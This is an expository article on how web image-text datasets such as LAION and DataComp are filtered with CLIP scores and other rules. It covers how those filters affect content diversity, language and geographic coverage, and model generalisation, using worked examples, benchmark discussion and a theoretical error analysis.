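# Filtering web-scale multimodal training data: effects on diversity and generalisation

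## How web image-text datasets are collected and filtered

An image-text pair is an image and the text that accompanied it on a web page. Models that connect pictures with language, such as image classifiers, image search systems and image generators like Stable Diffusion, learn from hundreds of millions or billions of these pairs. Developers scrape the pairs into a raw pool, test each one automatically, with no manual checks, and train on those that pass. Researchers call the testing step filtering, or pruning, and it usually removes most of the pool. LAION-5B, one of the largest public datasets, holds just under 6 billion pairs selected from about 50 billion.

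Dataset builders filter image-text pairs from the web because the text often has little to do with the image. But any rule that removes bad pairs also changes which languages, places, people and objects appear in what remains, so a model trained on the filtered data may handle some inputs better and others worse.

### Where the pairs come from

Most public datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that a recent snapshot covers around 3 billion pages. Dataset builders search the archive's metadata files for HTML image tags and keep those with alt-text. They then try to download each image from the address in its tag.

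Alt-text is a short description that a page's author can attach to an image. Browsers show it when the image fails to load, and screen readers read it aloud to blind users. Alt-text written for these people would make good training text, but many authors don't write it with them in mind. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the images that had it, 10.9% had uninformative text, such as "blank". Search engines also use alt-text to index images, so many site owners fill it with keywords to try to raise their ranking.

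File names used as captions are another common problem. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) shows a random sample of scraped pairs that includes a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found automatic file names used as titles and camera exposure settings used as descriptions in YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million items from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Only 15 million images had a title or description in natural English.

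*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes two opposite ways that early datasets dealt with this noise. Conceptual Captions cleaned alt-text aggressively and replaced specific names with general terms, so that a named actor might become "person". The result was about 3.3 million pairs. Google's ALIGN accepted far more noise and relied on quantity to compensate. Most later datasets fall somewhere between the two. They start with billions of pairs and use software to discard the worst.

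A few collections come up repeatedly in research on filtering. CommonPool is a raw pool of 12.8 billion pairs that Gadre and colleagues took from Common Crawl for DataComp, a public competition. Entrants filter the pool and then train a standard model on their selection with fixed training code. The organisers' own best selection, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs. LAION-400M and LAION-5B come from the non-profit LAION, which released only the pairs that had passed its filter. LAION-5B contains 2.32 billion pairs in English (LAION-2B-en), 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not determine, often names of products or places. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after an outside researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. WebLI, which Gadre and colleagues list as PaLI-10B, is Google's private multilingual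 collection of roughly 10 billion images, built for its PaLI models. Of these collections, CommonPool is the most useful for studying filters, because outsiders can compare what a filter keeps with what it removes.

### How CLIP learns to match images and text

The most widely used filter relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors for an image and its own text are close together.

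Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of *N* image-text pairs. For each batch, they computed the cosine similarity between every image and every text, giving an *N* × *N* table. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The *N* true pairs lie on the table's diagonal, and the other *N*² − *N* entries are mismatched pairs. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones. OpenAI used a batch size of 32,768, so each step uses 32,768 true pairs and more than a billion mismatched ones.

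Write *u*ᵢ for the vector of image *i* and *v*ᵢ for the vector of its text, each scaled to length one, so that their dot product is the cosine similarity. The quantity that training minimises is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct text, among all the texts in the batch, given the image. The second is the probability of the correct image given the text. The temperature τ controls how sharply the model separates near misses from true matches, and the model learns it along with its other parameters. A file name used as a caption harms training because it pulls the bicycle's vector towards a string of characters unrelated to bicycles.

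Once trained, CLIP can classify images into categories for which it never received labelled examples. A user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", then runs the sentences through the text encoder and the image through the image encoder. The predicted class is the one whose sentence vector is closest to the image's vector. Accuracy measured this way is called zero-shot accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2%, the same as an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

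CLIP's own training data matters for filtering. OpenAI collected the 400 million pairs, which it has never released, by searching for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries. The base list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and OpenAI added common word pairs, article titles and dictionary concepts. CLIP therefore works far better in English than in other languages, and its training data probably includes fewer examples of subjects that English Wikipedia covers thinly.

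### From training objective to filter

The CLIP score of an image-text pair is the cosine similarity that a trained CLIP model, called the teacher model, gives to its image and text. Developers filter by scoring every pair in the raw pool and keeping those above a threshold. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) points out that filtering pursues the same objective as training, but makes the pairs match better by changing the data instead of the model. A filter of this kind therefore favours pairs that agree with what the teacher has already learned, and can reject a correct caption in an unfamiliar language for the same reason it rejects a wrong one.

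### The filters in order

Teams use different steps in different orders, but most run the tests that need the least computation first. The pool shrinks before any test runs. Gadre and colleagues found 88 billion distinct pairs of image URL and text in Common Crawl, tried to download about 40 billion, and obtained 16.8 billion. Some downloads failed because of dead links or throttled connections.

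Safety filters usually come first. For CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues rated every caption with Detoxify, a language model that detects insults, threats, obscenity and similar content, and dropped the pair if any rating exceeded 0.1. A second classifier detected sexually explicit images. Together, the two filters removed about 19% of the downloads. Spot checks showed that Detoxify performed poorly on multilingual text, acronyms and innuendo, so even this step may treat languages unequally. The team also removed near-copies of images in their test sets, about 3% of the pool, to keep test images out of the training data. For LAION-5B, LAION tried to remove illegal images but only tagged other offensive material, leaving users to decide whether to exclude it.

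Simple rules on language, caption length and image size come next. The "basic" filter in DataComp keeps a pair if its caption is in English and longer than two words and five characters, and if the shorter side of the image exceeds 200 pixels and the longer side is less than three times the shorter. LAION required captions of at least 5 characters and image files of at least 5 kilobytes. The effect of the language rule depends heavily on the software. Out of the same 128 million pairs, the language detector fastText classified 63 million captions as English, while CLD3 classified only 25.6 million. Captions are hard to classify because they are short and may contain product or place names, which often belong to no particular language.

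CLIP-score thresholds remove most of the image-text pairs that the LAION and DataComp pipelines discard. Both pipelines computed the scores with CLIP models that OpenAI had released in two sizes, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14.

| Dataset or filter | Teacher model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.30 |
| LAION-2B-en (English part of LAION-5B) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.28 |
| Rest of LAION-5B | multilingual CLIP ViT-B/32 for other languages | 0.26 |
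| DataComp, top 30% of the pool | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.243 |
| DataComp, top 30% of the pool | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.281 |

A threshold chosen for one scoring model does not carry over to another. On CommonPool, a threshold of 0.30 keeps 20% of the pairs with ViT-B/32 but less than 10% with ViT-L/14. The methods for choosing thresholds also differ. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, chose 0.30 after looking at examples, whereas Gadre and colleagues tried many thresholds and chose the one that produced the best models on their tests.

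A very high score can also indicate a poor training pair, because CLIP recognises printed text. An image that consists mostly of words will score highly with a caption that repeats them, although the pair teaches a model little about what things look like. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore set both a lower and an upper limit for *DanQing*, a Chinese dataset. They scored pairs with a CLIP model trained on Chinese, then discarded the lowest-scoring pairs as poor matches and the highest-scoring pairs because their images often contained little except text.

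*What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) lists several newer filters that replace or supplement the plain CLIP score. Data filtering networks (DFN) are models trained specifically to select pairs, and their selections have produced some of the strongest CLIP models. T-MARS is designed to remove pairs that match only because the image contains the caption as printed text. Sieve compares the alt-text with captions that another model writes for the image. ACID and ACED pick useful pairs batch by batch during training.

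DataComp added a filter based only on image content. Gadre and colleagues sorted the pool's images into 100,000 clusters of similar images and kept a cluster only if it was the nearest to at least one ImageNet training image. DataComp-1B consists of the pairs that passed both this filter and the CLIP-score filter. The image filter deliberately narrows the content, removing even a well-captioned photograph if nothing in ImageNet resembles it.

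The simplest form of deduplication, used by LAION, deletes repeated combinations of address and text, but it misses copies of a photograph hosted on different websites. Better methods compare image vectors. Shen and colleagues, for example, grouped images whose vectors were close together and kept one image from each group. Deduplication can come early or late in a pipeline.

Some developers balance concepts by limiting how many image-text pairs each one can contribute, so that common subjects do not crowd out rare ones. OpenAI took at most 20,000 pairs per query when it built CLIP's training set. MetaCLIP, a later project, reconstructed OpenAI's query list to apply a similar limit to public data.

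To build the recent DanQing dataset, Shen and colleagues started from pages that Common Crawl had labelled as Chinese in 2024 and 2025.

| Step | Pairs left (millions) | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled Chinese | 1,050 | – |
| Safety, caption length, blocked websites | 706 | 67% |
| Successful download | 475 | 67% |
| Text quality and text safety | 397 | 84% |
| Image quality, image safety, near-duplicates | 178 | 45% |
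| CLIP score within both limits | about 153 | 86% |
| Released dataset | about 100 | 65% |

Fewer than one in ten pairs survived DanQing's filtering, a proportion close to LAION-5B's, but the two datasets lost most of their pairs at different steps. Filtering by CLIP score removed around 90% of LAION's candidates but only 14% of the DanQing pairs that reached that step. This must be partly because Shen and colleagues had already removed so many pairs, so it is hard to judge how strict a threshold is without knowing which steps came before it.

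### A worked example

Suppose a raw pool contains five pairs, and a developer applies an English-trained CLIP with a threshold of 0.28. The scores here are invented.

| Image | Text | CLIP score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on a beach | "Golden retriever running on a beach" | 0.34 | kept |
| A shop banner with the words "Summer sale" | "Summer sale" | 0.33 | kept |
| A hurdy-gurdy on a workbench | "Old hurdy-gurdy before repair" | 0.29 | kept |
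| A woman selling mangoes at a market | "Mwanamke akiuza maembe sokoni" | 0.19 | lost |
| A bicycle | "IMG_2187.jpg" | 0.15 | lost |

The filter removed the file name, as intended, but it also removed the Swahili caption, which means "a woman selling mangoes at the market" and describes its image as accurately as any text in the table. It kept the banner, although the caption only repeats the printed words, and the hurdy-gurdy example barely passed.

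Lowering the threshold to 0.18 would keep the Swahili caption and still exclude the bicycle. But in a real pool, millions of English captions that do not fit their images also score around 0.19, so the lower threshold would keep them too. A multilingual teacher works better, and LAION used one for the non-English part of LAION-5B. The DataComp thresholds use OpenAI's original models for every language. Gadre and colleagues found that raising the threshold on CommonPool increased the share of English captions among the remaining pairs, even though they had applied no language rule.

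### Three changes at once

The example also shows why a filter's effect on a model is hard to explain. Filtering cut the dataset from five pairs to three, raised the share of captions that describe the scene from three in five to two in three, and lowered the share of non-English captions from one in five to zero. Every filter can change the amount of data, the share of well-matched pairs, and the mix of content at the same time, so any of the three could be the reason a model trained on the filtered data does better or worse than one trained on the whole pool.

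A random subset of the same size as the filtered one helps to separate these effects. Random selection reduces the amount of data but, apart from chance variation, keeps the same share of good matches and the same mix of content. The difference in results between the full pool and the random subset therefore measures the effect of having less data, and the difference between the random subset and the filtered one measures how much choosing these particular pairs helps or harms.

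A fair comparison also requires each model to process the same number of examples in training, counting repeats. Researchers call this number the samples seen. A model with a tenth of the data then goes through it ten times.

The measured benefit of a filter can depend on whether the control is the full pool or a random subset of the same size. Gadre and colleagues trained models on a pool of 128 million pairs and on subsets of it, with 128 million samples seen in each run. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 17.6% for the full pool, 10.7% for a random tenth, and 19.8% for the tenth with the highest CLIP ViT-L/14 scores. The filtered subset therefore beat the full pool by only 2.2 percentage points, but using less data had lowered accuracy by 6.9 points and choosing the pairs by CLIP score had raised it by 9.1.

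The control still does not separate two of the three changes. The 9.1 points could come from better-matched captions, from a mix of content that happens to suit ImageNet, or from both. To separate these, a researcher has to hold the mix constant as well, for instance by keeping the top 10% of pairs within each language instead of the top 10% overall. Every language then has the same pass rate (the share of its pairs that survives the filter), so the selection has the same language mix as the pool. The same method works for regions or types of object if researchers can label billions of pairs by region or object with reasonable accuracy.

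## How diversity and generalisation are measured

Researchers need a measure of diversity to tell how far a filter has changed the mix of content, and they use "diversity" for at least four properties of a dataset. The first is the number of distinct concepts, or kinds of thing, that the image-text pairs show. The second is evenness, or how equally the pairs are spread across those concepts. The third is variety within a concept, such as how much photographs of kitchens differ from each other. The fourth is coverage of languages, places and people.

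A filter can raise one of these measures and lower the rest. In an invented example, a raw pool of 1,000 pairs has 900 pictures of dogs, 60 of bicycles, 30 of mangoes and 10 of hurdy-gurdies. A filter keeps 60 of the dog pictures, all the bicycle and mango pictures, and none of the hurdy-gurdy pictures.

| Property | Raw pool | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct concepts | 4 | 3 |
| Share of the most common concept | 90% | 40% |
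| Dog breeds | 35 | 8 |
| Languages in the captions | 6 | 1 |

The filtered data is more evenly distributed but contains fewer concepts, breeds and languages, so whether it counts as more diverse depends on the measure used.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that adds disparity, which is how different the categories are from each other. Forty dog breeds have much lower disparity than forty unrelated objects, even though the number of categories is the same.

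### The Vendi score

The Vendi score measures diversity using only a way to compare items with each other, so it doesn't need the labels that counting concepts requires and web data lacks. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2023) adapted it from ecology, where the diversity of a population is its effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, and the number falls towards one as a single species becomes dominant.

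The calculation starts with *n* images and a similarity function that gives 1 for identical images and 0 for completely different ones. The similarities between all pairs of images form an *n* × *n* matrix *K*. Dividing *K* by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the population shares of different species. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

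$$VS=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

An eigenvalue of zero adds nothing to the sum. The score is *n* if all the images are completely different and 1 if they are all identical.

Take four images that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, so the score is 2, the number of distinct images. If a filter removes both images in one pair, the remaining two are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the score falls to 1. If it removes one image from each pair, the score stays at 2 because it has removed only duplicates.

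The Vendi score also depends on evenness and disparity. Removing one of the original four images leaves two copies of one picture and one of the other, and the score is 1.89. If all four images remain but the two pictures have a similarity of 0.5, the score is 1.75. A change in the score therefore does not show which property of the data changed.

Su and colleagues tested how well 21 measures, including the Vendi score, follow each property. They built series of five datasets that differed in only one property, for example with the number of categories rising from 10 to 50, and checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. The Vendi score's rank correlation with the true order was at least 0.9 for number, evenness and disparity on simulated data, and averaged 0.77 on sentences from Wikipedia. None of the 21 measures responded to one property alone. The experiment did not cover images.

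Removing a rare group from the data barely changes the score. Friedman and Dieng give a formula that calculates the overall score from each group's score and share of the data when the groups have nothing in common. Suppose a majority with 99% of the images and a minority with 1% each have a score of 50. The formula gives 52.9 for the whole collection, so removing the minority lowers the score by only about 5%. To find out whether a filter excludes such a group, a developer has to look at the group separately, for instance at its pass rate.

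The score also depends on the encoder that supplies the similarities. Friedman and Dieng scored the categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, using two kinds of similarity. With raw pixel values, aquarium fish were among the most diverse categories because their colour and brightness vary, while cockroaches were among the least diverse because they often appear on white backgrounds. With vectors from Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, clocks and keyboards scored as highly diverse and castles did not. Castles may score low because ImageNet has a castle class, so Inception learned to give castles similar vectors. An encoder could also give similar vectors to objects that were rare in its training data, which would make them look less varied than they are.

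Rankings can still agree across encoders. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares methods for generating ideas with language models, using Vendi scores from five text encoders. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from the main encoder. Su and colleagues found larger disagreements for some other measures, so it is safer to compare only scores from the same encoder.

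The Vendi score does not measure quality. Random noise can score highly, so if the score falls after filtering, the drop may be partly due to removing low-quality data. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

### Diversity in web datasets

Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) measured the quality and diversity of mOSCAR, a collection of 303 million web documents in 163 languages that mix text with images. They had filtered the documents heavily. One step kept a paragraph or image only if it matched something in its own document better than it matched most of 63 random alternatives. They then compared mOSCAR with other datasets. The text scores cover only English documents, and the text and image scores come from different encoders.

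| Dataset | Vendi score, text | Vendi score, images |
|---|---|---|
| mOSCAR | 69.1 | 55.7 |
| mmc4 | 67.9 | – |
| OBELICS | 58.5 | – |
| WIT | 73.3 | 36.1 |
| LAION-400M | – | 67.6 |

WIT, which comes from Wikipedia, had the most diverse text and the least diverse images, so a score for one is weak evidence about the other. LAION-400M had the most diverse images even though LAION had filtered it by CLIP score.

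Futeral and colleagues estimated text quality using perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. OBELICS had the highest-quality and least diverse text, which is consistent with a trade-off between quality and diversity. But WIT's text was more diverse than mOSCAR's and about equal in quality, so the comparison is weak evidence for a general trade-off.

The team also compared images from mOSCAR's English documents with images from documents in 50 randomly chosen languages. The multilingual sample scored 54.8 and the English one 52.4, a difference that could be chance because it is about as large as the standard error of the multilingual score (2.3). Futeral and colleagues wrote that their filters necessarily reduced diversity, but they did not report scores for the unfiltered documents, so the size of any loss is unknown.

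Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied coverage of places in three English-language datasets: a cleaned version of LAION-2B-en, DataComp-1B, and CC12M, a Google collection of about 12 million pairs. They selected captions that mention any of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and flags. A language model then found the place names in each caption and identified the country using a geographical database. On 5,000 LAION captions the team had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the model named were correct, and it found 93% of the countries in the hand labels. A separate classifier removed images that did not show the subject.

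The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the image-caption pairs with an identifiable country, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated with the size of its economy (0.82). Among Spanish captions from LAION's multilingual data, South America's share was 26.4%, which suggests that keeping only English captions can change a dataset's geography considerably. However, more than half of the English captions gave no location, and for kitchens in the LAION data, 83% gave none.

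Basu and colleagues then asked whether countries with more images also have more diverse ones. For each subject, they calculated a Vendi score for every country with more than 100 images, using CLIP ViT-B/32 as the encoder. The rank correlation between a country's image count and its diversity score averaged 0.54 in the LAION data and 0.67 in DataComp-1B. The correlation varied by subject in the LAION data, from 0.25 for apartments to 0.93 for valleys. Norway had more images than Mexico but a lower diversity score. Captions from Norway mostly described mountains, scenery and bridges, while those from Mexico covered a wider range of themes, including the police and migrants.

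More images of a country therefore do not guarantee more variety among them. Even the moderate correlation may be partly due to sample size, because small samples tend to give lower Vendi scores. All three datasets had already been filtered, so these results do not separate the effect of filtering from the imbalance of the web itself.

### ImageNet, its shifted versions and DataComp's 38 tasks

Generalisation is how well a model handles inputs that differ from those it was trained on. Researchers usually test it by introducing a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the test data and the data on which a model was trained or is usually judged. Many of the tests are variants of ImageNet. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, describe five:

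- ImageNet-V2 repeats the procedure that produced the original test set, with new photographs and small differences in how crowd workers selected them.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes.
- ImageNet-R contains art, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, from unusual angles and in unusual positions. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
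- ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ResNet-50, an older classifier, got wrong.

DataComp tests each model zero-shot on 38 tasks and averages the results. The tasks include ImageNet, the five variants above and a sixth called ImageNet-O. Others range from recognising satellite images to detecting cancer in tissue samples. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The best known of these uses COCO, a set of photographs with captions written by people.

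### Effective robustness

Accuracy on a shifted test is hard to interpret by itself, because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on its variants too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points rather than 5.

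Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that its standard score predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\right)$$

The function β is fitted to the results of ordinary models trained on ImageNet. Researchers convert each accuracy *x* to its logit, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale the models' results lie close to a straight line, which researchers use to predict the results of any new model. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes a version that fits the line to average accuracy over several shifted tests.

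Suppose the line for ImageNet-V2 is logit(shifted) = logit(standard) − 0.57. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of 1.10. Subtracting 0.57 gives 0.53, or 63% accuracy. This invented line matches the drop of about 12 points on ImageNet-V2 that Fang and colleagues report for most ImageNet models. They report that OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6 points. The table applies the line to models that follow these patterns and to the two hypothetical models from Taori and colleagues.

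| Model | Standard test | Shifted test | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ImageNet model | 75% | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| CLIP | 75% | 69% | 63% | +6 |
| First hypothetical model | 80% | 75% | 69% | +6 |
| Second hypothetical model | 90% | 76% | 84% | −8 |

Fang and colleagues point out that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same. This makes effective robustness useful for studying filters, because if filtering changes it, the smaller amount of data is unlikely to be the reason.

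But a filter can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted test. If a filter lowered the typical model's ImageNet accuracy from 75% to 60% and its shifted accuracy from 63% to 55%, its effective robustness would rise from 0 to +9 points. Taori and colleagues recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy, which here is −8 points.

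More seriously, the result depends on which test counts as standard. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on Flickr images from YFCC. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the standard test was made from YFCC data. In both cases, the models whose training data differed from the standard test scored low on it, which lowered the predicted score they had to beat.

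Shi and colleagues then predicted accuracy on shifted tests from two standard tests, one matching each source of training data. With ImageNet as the only standard test, models trained on 15 million LAION pairs had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points across four shifted tests. With both standard tests, the average was zero. Much of CLIP's apparent advantage in earlier studies may therefore come from comparing it with ImageNet models on ImageNet's own test. The correction requires knowing what each model was trained on, so researchers cannot apply it directly to models with secret training data.

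The same problem affects comparisons between filters. A filter that makes the training data more like ImageNet can raise accuracy on ImageNet more than on the shifted test sets. Effective robustness then falls, even though accuracy has improved on both.

### Tests of places, languages and income

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) used five test sets to examine whether models generalise to images such as a stove in a poor household or a landmark outside the West. Testing on sketches and unusual angles does not measure this.

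| Test set | Contents | Coverage | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 38,479 images of 289 household items | 63 countries, with each household's monthly income | Name the object |
| GeoDE | 61,940 images in 40 object classes | Six world regions | Name the object |
| Google Landmarks v2 (a diverse subset) | 1,542 images of 884 landmarks | 84 countries | Name the landmark |
| MaRVL | Concepts and images chosen by native speakers | Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish | Name the concept |
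| Crossmodal-3600 | 3,600 images with captions by native speakers | 36 languages | Match images with captions |

*GeoDE* (2023) introduces a dataset of object photographs taken by paid participants around the world and balanced across regions and classes. It reports that the stoves in these images are more varied than ImageNet's and look more used. A classifier could tell GeoDE images from Dollar Street images with 96.1% accuracy, so two test sets can both be geographically diverse and still look very different. A model's result on one may not carry over to the other.

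Crossmodal-3600 has 100 images for each language, but Pouget and colleagues argue that it tests knowledge of languages more than knowledge of cultures. Many of its images from non-Western countries look like tourist photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars. When all the captions were in English, the team found no significant difference in retrieval between models trained only on English pairs and models trained on pairs from all languages.

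Pouget and colleagues therefore introduced another test, few-shot geo-localisation. A researcher fits a linear classifier to the output of a trained model's image encoder to predict where a photograph comes from, using only 5, 10 or 25 examples per country or region. The encoder does not change, so high accuracy means that its vectors already contain information about place. They ran the test on images from Dollar Street, GeoDE and Crossmodal-3600. Usefully, the test does not depend on the language of captions or class names, but it does not show whether the model can name the objects in the photographs. For example, a model could recognise a country from its road signs or vegetation and still mislabel a stove photographed there.

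### Why a filter tuned on ImageNet can look harmless

A benchmark can only reveal damage to the kinds of images it contains. Pouget and colleagues note that ImageNet's images come mostly from a few Western countries, and that COCO's have nearly the same geographical distribution. If 95% of a test's images are Western, a filter that raises accuracy on those by 3 points and lowers it by 20 points on the rest will look like an improvement, because overall accuracy rises by 1.85 points.

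Some filters use ImageNet directly, as DataComp's image filter does. Gadre and colleagues also tested a text filter that keeps English captions containing the name of an ImageNet class. Both tend to remove subjects that ImageNet does not test, so a model trained on the filtered data may become worse at recognising those subjects without scoring lower on ImageNet. The shifted versions of ImageNet do little to reveal this loss, because they mostly change how objects look and keep the same classes.

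A filter can favour ImageNet even if its rules don't mention ImageNet. When developers choose a filter's threshold by comparing test scores, as DataComp's organisers did, the choice of tests influences which data are kept. Averaging over many tasks only partly solves this. In DataComp, a loss of 19 points on one task lowers the 38-task average by half a point. Gadre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and this average, but ImageNet accuracy correlated negatively with performance on some individual tasks.

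Higher ImageNet scores can also hide a wider accuracy gap between regions. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) reports that models with better scores on ImageNet and its variants had a larger accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street. On GeoDE, their gap was no smaller than that of models with lower scores.

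## Theory and scaling laws: when removing data helps

Filtering raises the average quality of the image-text pairs but leaves fewer of them. To study when this tradeoff is worthwhile, some researchers prove theorems about simplified data, in which they can specify exactly how many pairs are mismatched. Others train many real models and fit a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from the amount of data and training. Both approaches are much more informative about quality and quantity than about diversity.

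### A simplified model of mismatched pairs

Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, analysed a simplified version of CLIP. They represent the content of an image as a list of *r* random numbers, *z*, and the content of its text as another list, *z̃*. The image *x* and text *x̃* that the model receives are

$$x=Uz+\xi,\qquad \tilde{x}=\tilde{U}\tilde{z}+\tilde{\xi}$$

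The matrix *U* turns the content into image measurements, such as pixel values, and *Ũ* does the same for text. *ξ* and *ξ̃* are random noise. With probability η the pair is correctly matched, so *z̃* equals *z*. Otherwise the text describes other content, drawn independently. If η is 0.1, nine pairs in ten have an unrelated caption.

The encoders are linear: each multiplies its input by a matrix, and the similarity of an image and a text is the dot product of the two results. The training loss has the same aim as CLIP's, but it omits the exponentials and logarithms and adds a penalty that stops the matrices from growing without limit. The error depends on the angles between the directions the encoders pick out and the true directions in *U* and *Ũ*, and is zero if the directions coincide.

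With these simplifications, the solution has an exact formula. It depends on the data only through the average product of image and text:

$$S_n\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\tilde{x}_i^{\top}=\eta\,U\tilde{U}^{\top}+\text{random error of order }\sqrt{d/n}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the number of measurements per image or per text, whichever is larger. Matched pairs push the average towards *UŨ*ᵀ, the link between images and text that the encoders have to learn. Mismatched pairs have random effects that cancel out, so they don't bias the encoders, but they weaken the signal to a fraction η of its full strength while the random error stays about the same.

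Dividing the random error by the signal gives an error proportional to 1/(η√*n*). An earlier theorem gave this rate as an upper bound, and Pareek and colleagues proved a lower bound with the same dependence on η and *n*, so a better analysis of unfiltered training could not improve the rate. Halving η, the share of matched pairs, doubles the error, as does losing three quarters of the data.

### Training, filtering and training again

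The filter in the theorem works in three steps:

1. Train a teacher model on the first half of the unfiltered pairs.
2. Score every pair in the second half with the teacher and keep those above a threshold.
3. Train a new model on the pairs that remain.

A perfect filter would leave η*n* pairs, all correctly matched, and the error would be proportional to 1/√(η*n*). The teacher is imperfect, because it has learned from the same noisy data. Pareek and colleagues nevertheless proved that, with the best threshold and *r* of at least 2, the error is with high probability at most of the order of

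$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{r\,d}{\eta\,n}},\ \sqrt{\frac{r^{3}d}{n}}\right\}$$

This omits a smaller term of order 1/*n* and factors that depend on the noise. The theorem also requires *n* to be at least of order *d*/η², since with fewer pairs the teacher might not have learned enough to be useful.

The first expression is smaller when η is above about 1/*r*², and it depends on η and *n* in the same way as for a perfect filter. The second applies when η is lower and does not depend on η, so the teacher can, surprisingly, beat a filter that identifies every matched pair correctly. This happens because some mismatched pairs are similar by chance, such as a photograph of one beach with a caption about another. These pairs get positive scores, and if the filter keeps them, they contribute to the signal instead of cancelling out.

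The second case probably matters little for models like CLIP. When η < 1/*r*², the data requirement means that *n* must be at least of the order of *dr*⁴. With vectors of 300 numbers and at least as many measurements, that is more than two trillion pairs, compared with 12.8 billion in CommonPool.

Take *n* = 1,000,000 and η = 0.1, and leave out all constants, including *r* and *d*.

| Training data | Rate | Value |
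|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1/(η√*n*) | 0.0100 |
| Filtered, η above 1/*r*² | 1/√(η*n*) | 0.0032 |
| Filtered, η below 1/*r*² | 1/√*n* | 0.0010 |

The last row applies only if *r* is 2 or 3, and its true value is *r* times larger relative to the row above. For any larger *r*, filtering cuts the error to about a third. Unfiltered training would need ten million pairs to reach the same error. The benefit grows as the data get worse. Filtering cuts the error by a factor of 1.4 if half the pairs are matched and by a factor of ten if only 1% are, provided the dataset is large enough for the theorem to apply.

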